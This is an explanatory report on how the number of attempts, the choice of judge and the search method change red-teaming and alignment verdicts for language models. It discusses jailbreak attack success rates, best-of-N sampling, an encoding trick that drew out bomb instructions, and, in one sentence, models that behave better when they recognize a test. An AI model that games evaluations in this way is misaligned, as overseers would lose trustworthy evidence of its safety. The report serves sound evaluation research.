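# How the strength of an evaluator's search determines alignment verdicts

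## What an evaluator's search is, and how a verdict comes out of it

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI models to find out whether they are safe to release and use. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in words, or an agent, a language model with tools that let it run code, send messages or move money. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide on a release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts.

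Most alignment tests are searches. An evaluator looks for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, a setup that brings out a dangerous skill, a pattern in the model's internal activity, or two inputs that the model confuses but people can tell apart. What the evaluator finds depends on the model and on the strength of the search, or its optimization pressure, which is how hard the evaluator looks for a given result. This strength includes the number of attempts, the computing power, the access to the model, the aim of the search and the power of the tools.

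The result of a tax audit also depends on how hard the inspectors look. An inspector who spends an hour checking that a company's totals add up will clear most companies. A team that spends a year checking every receipt will find an error at most companies, even if it is only a taxi fare recorded in the wrong month. The inspector may therefore call a company's books compliant and the team may call the same books non-compliant, without either making a mistake. The puzzle for AI evaluation is how much of a verdict is due to the model and how much to the search.

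### The five parts of a search

A search needs a space of things to try, an objective, a budget, a judge, and a rule that turns the findings into a verdict. The objective is the quantity that the evaluator tries to maximize or minimize, such as the harmfulness of a reply. The budget is the measurable part of search strength, counted in attempts, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), expert hours or money. The judge is the person, program or model that classifies each output as a failure or a success. The verdict is the evaluator's conclusion, such as "safe", "unsafe", "capable" or "aligned with human perception".

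Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, write out a search of this kind in full. They hold the prompt fixed and search over trajectories, the sequences of words, tool calls and tool responses that could follow it. Deployed models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many trajectories. The usual test runs each task once or a few times, often with the model always taking its likeliest next word. That records what the agent happened to do, when the evaluator wants to know what it could do. Lin and colleagues' program gives priority to the branches that look most likely to turn unsafe, and it ignores any trajectory less than ε times as likely as a typical one of the same length, where ε is a small number that the evaluator picks. The result is a safety score:

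safety score = (total probability of the counted trajectories that the judge labels safe) ÷ (total probability of all counted trajectories)

As an invented example, suppose an agent tidying a mailbox behaves well on 97 percent of that probability and deletes mail it should keep on the other 3 percent. A single run along the likeliest path would probably return "safe". A rule that fails any agent with at least one unsafe trajectory returns "unsafe". The safety score is 0.97, though a smaller ε would include rarer trajectories and might change the score.

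The strength of a search depends on how it chooses its runs as well as how many it gets. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) took 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios and weighted each failure from 1, for a botched lookup, to 5, for an irreversible action. They then replayed the recordings to several search policies, keeping the agent, the judge and the number of runs the same. With 50 runs, a policy that spread them evenly across scenarios found 25 percent of the weighted failures that a search with perfect foresight would have found. A policy that used the features of each scenario, and used each result to choose where to look next, found 86 percent. The search objective also mattered. A policy that targeted the scenarios with the highest failure rate found 67 percent, and the same policy with severity weights found 82 percent.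 At 700 runs, when most of the recordings had been used, the even spread found 81 percent and the directed policies nearly 100 percent.

The search space can be flawed before the search begins. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity that earlier researchers had used to claim that attacks of this sort succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against two OpenAI models. A helpful answer to one of the prompts would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

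A judge's errors also directly affect the result. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags. On average, the measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. But the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second.

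An evaluator also needs a rule for turning the results of a search into a verdict. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) defines testing as producing evidence under specified conditions, and evaluation as judging that evidence against defined criteria. Under the simplest rule, a model passes if the search found no failure and fails if it found at least one. Other rules set a tolerable failure rate, which requires deciding what to count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, drew five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2 percent) had a response more harmful than a stock refusal. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

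Kaur concludes that a harm rate always depends on the method used to draw out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed adversary and the sampling, as well as on the model. Changing any of those four evaluation choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Four practices that run into the problem

In red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The verdict is about those safeguards, and the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the red team obtained a reply that the judge called harmful, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But the outcome varies with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report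 2026*, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

Tests of dangerous capability check whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer networks. Evaluators often have to use stand-in tasks. For example, they cannot ethically watch an amateur build a biological weapon, so they may give the model an exam on the relevant biology. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The strategy uses such tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and red-teaming to decide whether the safeguards suffice. A low score means little without elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, extra compute or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out what a model can do. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among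 other techniques, raised performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times. They also concede that further improvement is always possible, so the method has no natural stopping point.

Other evaluators examine a model's internals. A language model computes its output through layers of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from them, such as whether a request is harmful. The evaluator searches over possible probes, and the verdict is that the model does or does not carry the information. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. They count the system as "knowing" a reason for its output if a probe could predict that reason from the activations, even if the system cannot put it into words. A more powerful probe may predict more reasons, so under this definition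 the choice of probe can affect which systems count as misaligned.

Metamer studies test whether a model is aligned with human perception, which is separate from alignment with human intentions. A metamer, or identically represented input, is an input that a model represents almost exactly as it represents another. Researchers might start with an image of random noise and alter it step by step until the model's internal response matches its response to a photograph. Then they ask people whether the result looks more like the photograph or the noise. If people pick the photograph, the verdict is that the model is aligned. The general problem is clearest in these studies, because *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports an objective under which every model tested looked badly aligned.

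### Three claims inside the word "unsafe"

Calling a model unsafe can mean that a failure exists, that it happens often in ordinary use, or that a particular adversary could produce it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, describes a case where these three differ. One system reliably gave bomb-making instructions if the request came in an unusual encoding, and this came to light only after the system's release. The failure had existed all along, but hardly any ordinary user would have encountered it. An adversary could have produced it at will, but only if they already knew the trick or managed to find it.

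One reproduced example is enough to show that a behaviour exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it does not estimate a rate. Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder, and according to the Singapore agenda, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Claims about ordinary use need test inputs that resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the prompts within a set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The attack prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

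For the claim about an adversary, the evaluator needs a threat model, a statement of who might misuse a system and with what resources, access and goals. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes non-state attackers unusually concretely. They are roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals, spend several months and up to one million euros on a single operation, and start with no access to the target. Few red teams have that much to spend. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating with advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

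### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when pushed, and a propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The EU code lists hacking skill and self-replication as capabilities, and discriminatory bias, making things up and power-seeking as propensities.

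A test result can reflect both skill and tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. It will do worse at persuasion tasks, and an evaluator who sees only the score may put this down to lack of skill. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore measures hazardous knowledge, refusals and the harm in actual replies separately. One model may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, while another may refuse nearly every request but give usable instructions on the few it answers.

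Search strength also affects the measurement of capabilities and propensities differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Pushing hard is then the right way to measure a capability, because otherwise a failure could reflect a lack of either skill or effort. A propensity, by contrast, is a tendency to behave in a certain way under particular circumstances. Romero and colleagues place propensities on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound between which a tendency leads to the right answer, so a model can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. To locate a model on the scale, researchers shift its tendency with instructions and observe which items it gets right. But if instructions can shift a tendency, so can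 a search. An evaluator who tries a thousand scenarios until a model lies has shown that the model can lie, but not whether it tends to.

### Checks on the search itself

Evaluators can test a search as well as a model. A planted failure, or positive control, is a known fault or hidden skill deliberately put into a model, and a search that misses it was too weak for faults of that kind. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models with a known capability for such tests, but almost none publish how often their search detects it. A null model, or negative control, is a system known to lack the property, such as an untrained network with random connections. If a probe appears to find knowledge there, its findings elsewhere are suspect. Evaluators can also increase the search budget and look for a plateau, the point beyond which a larger budget no longer changes the measured result.

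These checks matter because it is only a hypothesis that a strong enough search makes any model look unsafe, though the tax audit makes it sound more obvious than it is. The hypothesis could be true of metamers and false of red-teaming. It would be false wherever strengthening the search stops changing the results while some models still pass. Even where every model eventually fails, a stronger search might separate good models from bad ones better than a weak one. Kaur's analysis is consistent with this, since a red-team campaign is highly informative if it succeeds often against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones, but uninformative if it succeeds equally often against both.

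## What a pass and a fail each show at a given search strength

A search made of repeated attempts is the easiest kind to put into numbers. Let p be the chance that one attempt on a model produces a failure, and suppose this chance is the same on every attempt, whatever happened on the others. One attempt comes up clean with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all come up clean with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

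chance of at least one failure in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Unless p is zero, this chance approaches 100 percent as K grows. If a single failure is enough for a fail, an evaluator can therefore fail any flawed model by raising K enough, even a model that would probably pass at a smaller K.

### A bad model and an acceptable one

In a constructed example, a bad model fails in 1 attempt out of 100, an acceptable model fails in 1 out of 10,000, and 10 percent of the models that reach the evaluator are bad. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are bad and 900 are acceptable. If each model gets 10 attempts, on average 9.6 of the bad models and 0.9 of the acceptable ones will fail at least once. If the evaluator knows only that a model failed, the probability that the model is bad is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 0.9), or 91 percent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

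| Attempts (K) | Chance that a bad model fails | Chance that an acceptable model fails | Probability that the model is bad, after a fail | Probability that the model is bad, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 463 | 99% | 4.5% | 71% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 63% | 15% | practically zero |

A pass after 10 attempts lowers the probability that a model is bad only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, because nine out of ten bad models pass too. A pass after 10,000 attempts makes it nearly certain that the model is not bad, but a fail raises the probability that it is bad only from 10 percent to 15 percent, because most acceptable models also fail.

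The likelihood ratio is the chance of a result from a bad model divided by the chance of the same result from an acceptable model. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For a fail, the ratio is 96 at 10 attempts, 22 at 463 and 1.6 at 10,000. For a pass at the same numbers of attempts, it is 0.91, about 0.01 and practically zero. With any two failure rates, more attempts move the ratio for a fail towards 1 and the ratio for a pass towards 0. So a longer search makes a pass stronger evidence that the model is acceptable, but makes a fail weaker evidence that it is bad.

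The middle row has 463 attempts because that number separates the two models best. The chance that a model survives k − 1 attempts and then fails on attempt k is p(1 − p)^(k − 1). As long as this chance is higher for the bad model, adding attempt k widens the gap between the two fail rates. The chances are equal when

0.01 × 0.99^(k − 1) = 0.0001 × 0.9999^(k − 1), which gives k − 1 = ln 100 ÷ ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 462.8

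The gap between the fail rates therefore widens up to attempt 463 and narrows from attempt 464. It is 94.5 percentage points at K = 463, compared with 9.5 at K = 10 and 37 at K = 10,000. K = 463 is the "best" budget if passing a bad model and failing an acceptable one count equally. An evaluator who considers one mistake worse than the other would choose a different budget.

A fail after 10,000 attempts is weakest as evidence when the evaluator reports only "we found a failure" and leaves out the number of failures. Over that many attempts, the bad model fails about 100 times and the acceptable model about once, so the count is enough to tell them apart. Kaur works out a harder case, in which a test of 520 prompts has to distinguish a model with a 1 percent harm rate from one with half that rate. Exactly one harmful reply favors the better model by a factor of about 7, because the worse model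 would be expected to give about five.

### What a clean run rules out

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the two failure rates in advance, but can still use n clean attempts to estimate an upper bound on p, the chance of failure on each attempt. The usual bound is the value of p at which n clean attempts in a row would have had only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n.

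In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples above 30. Some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above roughly 3 percent, which is less reassuring than "zero mortality".

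In the constructed example, 463 attempts without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.65 percent, 65 times the failure rate of the acceptable model. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Kaur applies the calculation to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Zero failures on it give an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

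These bounds look worse at the scale of deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 100,000 failures, though ordinary queries probably cause failures less often than attack prompts do.

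The 3/n bound also leaves out what the evaluator knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian calculation that includes this knowledge and keeps the whole range of plausible values of p. It warns that upper bounds can mislead when they are used in later decisions. A model with 100 clean attempts has an upper bound of 3 percent. An evaluator who reads that bound as an estimate will rank the model below one that failed once in 10,000 attempts, even though it may simply have been tested less.

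### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *How to Tell What's True about Statistical Inference*, bases a general account of evidence on the same idea. If data agree with a claim, but the method was practically guaranteed to find such agreement and could hardly have found a flaw, Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". A claim is supported to the extent that it passes a severe test, meaning one that was highly capable of showing the claim to be false. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

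The fail rates in the table can be read as severities. If a model passes, the severity of the claim "this is not the bad model" is the chance that the bad model would have failed, which rises from 9.6 percent at 10 attempts to 99 percent at 463. If it fails, the severity of the claim "this is not the acceptable model" is the chance that the acceptable model would have passed, which falls from 99.9 percent at 10 attempts to 37 percent at 10,000.

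Mayo's favourite example of a worthless success is a Texan who shoots at the side of a barn without aiming, then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. A red team that collects thousands of replies and decides afterwards which count as harmful is doing much the same thing.

Mayo (2025) would object to the table because *Severe Testing* warns against comparing two hypotheses that do not cover all the possibilities. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90 percent of swans are white" over it, but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90 percent rather than 30. "Bad" and "acceptable" also leave out possibilities, such as a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

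The remedy is to assess a series of claims separately. Mayo does this for a body of water whose measured mean temperature is 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151 has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. After 463 clean attempts on a model, the same method gives these figures:

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity after 463 clean attempts |
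|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 99% |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% |

The pass is strong evidence that the model is not bad but hardly any evidence that it is acceptable. The 3/n bound is the failure rate at which the severity reaches 95 percent. The 0.11 percent in the first table looked so reassuring because the example included only bad and acceptable models. Suppose instead that 10 percent of models are bad, 30 percent are middling, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 attempts, and 60 percent are acceptable. A pass at K = 463 still nearly rules out a bad model, but it lowers the probability of a middling one only from 30 to 25 percent.

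Many Bayesians reject severity as a measure of evidence. Mayo reports that they think only the probability of the observed data under the rival hypotheses matters, not the experimenter's rule for when to stop. This disagreement is smaller for red-teaming. If a team publishes every attempt, a Bayesian can use when the first failure came. In the constructed example, a first failure on attempt 7,000 points strongly to the acceptable model. If the team publishes only that it found a failure, a Bayesian also needs to know K before deciding whether the model is bad.

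### Attempts that are not independent

Mayo and Spanos add in *Error Statistics* (2011) that a test that fails to refute a hypothesis rules out only the errors it would probably have revealed. A large K does not guarantee that the test would have revealed a particular error. In the Singapore agenda's example, ten thousand requests in plain English would probably have missed the bomb-making flaw, because exposing it required an unusual encoding.

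The formula uses the same p for every attempt, but p varies from prompt to prompt. Two models can both fail on 1 percent of attempts on average if model A fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt and model B always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. An evaluator who tries 463 different prompts once each has a 99 percent chance of catching either model. If the evaluator instead picks one prompt at random and tries it 463 times, the chance is still 99 percent for model A but only 1 percent for model B.

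Real models lie between A and B. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against records of repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts. It described each prompt well, but not the average over all prompts. Average success usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts with a tiny p took very many attempts to succeed.

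If an evaluator tries n different prompts once each, and prompt i has its own failure chance pᵢ, the formula becomes:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this chance often comes from a handful of prompts with a high p, which a small test may not contain. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate p for every query in the test, including those that would nearly always get a harmless answer, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it may not hold for a new kind of attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*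 (2026) also extrapolates from a small test. It makes a few attempts per request, fits a Beta distribution to the spread of p across requests, and uses it to estimate the success rate at a much larger number of attempts.

Test prompts also come in families, because people who build test sets often write a few templates and paraphrase them. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For 500 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 147 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is roughly 2 percent rather than 0.6 percent.

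With a human red-teamer who adapts each prompt to the last reply, the overlap is total. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and a second trial requires a different person who starts again without the first person's notes. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented rates, that a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of 9. A fixed test that distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful reply to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also breaks 85 percent of safe models, the factor is only 1.5. Red teams usually publish only how often their attacks succeed, and the success rate against unsafe models is 90 percent in both cases.

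If a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them, even repeated campaigns are less reliable, because this hidden behavior affects all their results.

### Failures that are not equally serious

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats every response as a failure unless the judge labels it both safe and coherent. Its formula counts a rude reply and a recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. The failure rate is especially sensitive to where the judge draws the line between a safe answer and one that should have been a refusal.

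Counting all failures together can hide the grave ones. If one in ten of the bad model's failures is grave, its rate of grave failures is 1 in 1,000, and 463 attempts have a 63 percent chance of finding none. Counting grave failures separately, with their own upper bound, would be safer.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate with K. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 replies from a model that never fails will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm. So an evaluator who finds a failure late in a long search should first check that it is real and try to reproduce it.

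For some harms, a real failure matters even if the evaluator needed 10,000 attempts to find it. If an attacker can make 10,000 attempts and needs only one success, they have a 63 percent chance of succeeding against the "acceptable" model in the constructed example, so that model should not have been called acceptable.

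## The number of attempts: attack success rates in red-teaming

Red teams usually publish an attack success rate rather than the model's chance of failure per attempt. They often count a request as a success if at least one of K responses to it was harmful, so the rate rises with K even if the model doesn't change. A higher rate may therefore reflect a weaker model, a better attack, or only more attempts per request.

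Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared a new attack with an established one on the same version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The new attack had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring program picked the most harmful-looking response, and the request counted as a success if the judge called that response harmful. If each try has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful response, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one. The established attack got only one response per request, using the last of the 500 versions of the prompt it had worked through. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring it on the best result from 392 of those versions instead.

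They also reran the new attack to see how much of its success came from repetition, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20 percent under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of a harmful response for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one harmful response in 49 tries.

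Chu and colleagues measured 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per request and compared them with a baseline of sending each request once, unaltered. On a small Llama 2 model, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, most of the others stayed below 0.6, and the baseline was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each, and reached 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an attack works with K attempts should first show that it does better than sending the unaltered request K times.

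The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks safer. In a constructed example, an evenly defended model has a 1 percent chance of a harmful response on every request. An unevenly defended model has a 50 percent chance on a fifth of the requests and a 1 in 10,000 chance on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Success rate, evenly defended model | Success rate, unevenly defended model |
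|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 71% |

The uneven model looks ten times worse with one attempt per request and three times better with 100. Both rates are valid, the first for someone who asks once and gives up, and the second for someone who keeps asking.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make two attack success rates comparable. They introduce the conditions with an example from medicine, where researchers would not call one drug better than another just because more patients survived two years on the first than survived three years on the second.

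They call the first condition conceptual coherence. Each published rate estimates a quantity that the team would measure if it had unlimited data and a perfect judge, and two rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare those quantities. Comparing a rate based on the best of 392 responses with one based on a single response fails this condition, however carefully both teams worked.

Attack success rates with the same label may not be comparable. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack in a collection works. Others use it for the success rate of the single attack that works on the most requests. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the first rate is 100 percent and the second is 50 percent.

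For a rate to meet the second condition, measurement validity, the test requests must represent the harm in question and the judge must apply the intended standard. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers such questions has not necessarily broken any reasonable policy. In some categories, including adult content, single unaltered requests already "succeeded" 80 to 94 percent of the time.

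In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two jailbreak attacks reversed when they changed how many responses each attack could use. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.) They tested the attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests. The first attack could use up to 25 responses per request and succeeded on 64 percent of the requests. The second could use only one and succeeded on 32 percent. When both could use up to five, the first attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and the second's rose to 66 percent. The new limit also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance. They add that attacks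 using the same number of responses can still require different amounts of effort, because some use other models to write and revise their prompts.

### How a judge's mistakes build up

In the earlier example, the judge had the same overall accuracy on two equally unsafe systems, but the measured attack success rates were 60 and 46 percent. This happens if the judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and flags 30 percent of harmless ones on the first system, but catches 76 percent and flags 16 percent on the second. An evaluator who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference in its errors.

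The choice of judge can reverse rankings of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that measured attack success rates on two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the rates were 24 percent on Haiku and 40 percent on Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, they were 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

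False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts just as real failures do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and its mistakes are independent, a model that never fails will have a measured success rate of 39.5 percent after 50 attempts per request. The evenly defended model above would get the same score from a perfect judge after 50 attempts, so a reader could not distinguish the two models from the score alone. At 392 attempts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would give a model that never fails a score of 32 percent. Misses do not accumulate in the same way, because a judge that overlooks one harmful response may catch the next. Longer searches therefore tend to raise the measured rate.

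To see this in practice, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each. With a single response per request, all three of their judges had put the success rate at zero. With 100 responses the three judges disagreed widely:

| Judge | Success rate with 100 responses per request |
|---|---|
| Keyword check: any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts | 100% |
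| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

Some of the replies that passed the keyword check were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Both this classifier and the one used for Chouldechova and colleagues' figure of 0.83 came from Huang and colleagues, so that figure may also be too high. Still, the informal check suggests that the model refused all 50 requests on the first try but eventually gave a harmful answer to about 21 of them.

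The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Across eight attacks and three models, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 68 percent with the keyword check, 20 percent with the classifier and 27 percent with the language-model judge. One attack ranked first with the keyword check, at 96 percent, and last with the language-model judge, at 2.7 percent. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring only repeated the request.

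*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people. Human labellers rated 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22 percent, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless replies, four other published judges did only slightly better than chance. This shows how they perform on the flagged replies that make up an attack success rate. They may do better on ordinary output, since one judge had already flagged every reply in the sample.

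In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate. It fell to last place after a correction that multiplies each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. This correction suits a search that stops at the first flagged reply, but it is too harsh for one that continues and collects more. If precision is 22 percent and the judge's mistakes are independent, a request with one flagged reply has a 22 percent chance of at least one real failure, and a request with ten has a 92 percent chance. The paper therefore advises evaluators to collect several flagged replies per request. It found that a panel of judges helped less, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimously wrong.

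### Why success often grows slowly

Few evaluators can afford 10,000 attempts on every request, so they would like to predict the result from a smaller test. For a single request, the chance of staying unbroken, (1 − p)^K, shrinks exponentially. For a whole set of requests, researchers have often found a slower curve, called a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × K^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. When the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests the attack has not yet broken. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1 and ten times as many if b is 0.3.

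Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slow rise to the most resistant requests. A simple case shows how such requests can produce a power law. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average of (1 − p)^K is 1/(K + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 percent of requests unbroken, 99 leave 1 percent and 999 leave 0.1 percent.

More generally, they prove that a power law with exponent b appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). When b is small, many requests have p close to zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data. Attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no such concentration of resistant requests, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

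The explanation also lets an evaluator forecast the curve by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of attempts and calculating the rest. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered b this way with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than by fitting a line to the measured curve.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that b is constant. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests with two small open models. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely resistant requests rarer than a power law requires. A forecast that keeps b fixed at its early value would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after more attempts.

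Biroli tested this by fitting several curves to the first 100 attempts and extending them to 10,000. The bell-curve model's estimate of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average. The method described earlier, fitting a Beta distribution to p, was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. On the smaller model, the bell-curve model and the Beta method were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so a short test could not have shown which to trust.

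Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Near the end, the curve depends almost entirely on the most resistant request, and the curve for any single request is exponential. The change comes later in a larger set, so it is probably due to the set rather than the model.

Biroli's results also suggest that the choice of judge affects whether enough attempts appear to break every request. By the labels of one lenient judge, on the order of 100 attempts broke even the most resistant request on the smaller model, but in a blind check people agreed with only 14 percent of that judge's flags. People agreed with 79 percent of a second judge's flags. When Biroli used the second judge, or required both to agree, as many as 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts. The models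 had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the figures may not apply to those systems.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may also want to know what will happen across many different queries after release. To extrapolate from the ten highest failure chances in a small test, Jones and colleagues convert each query's p to a score:

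ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, and the forecast extends that line. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse cases, which concerned instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents.

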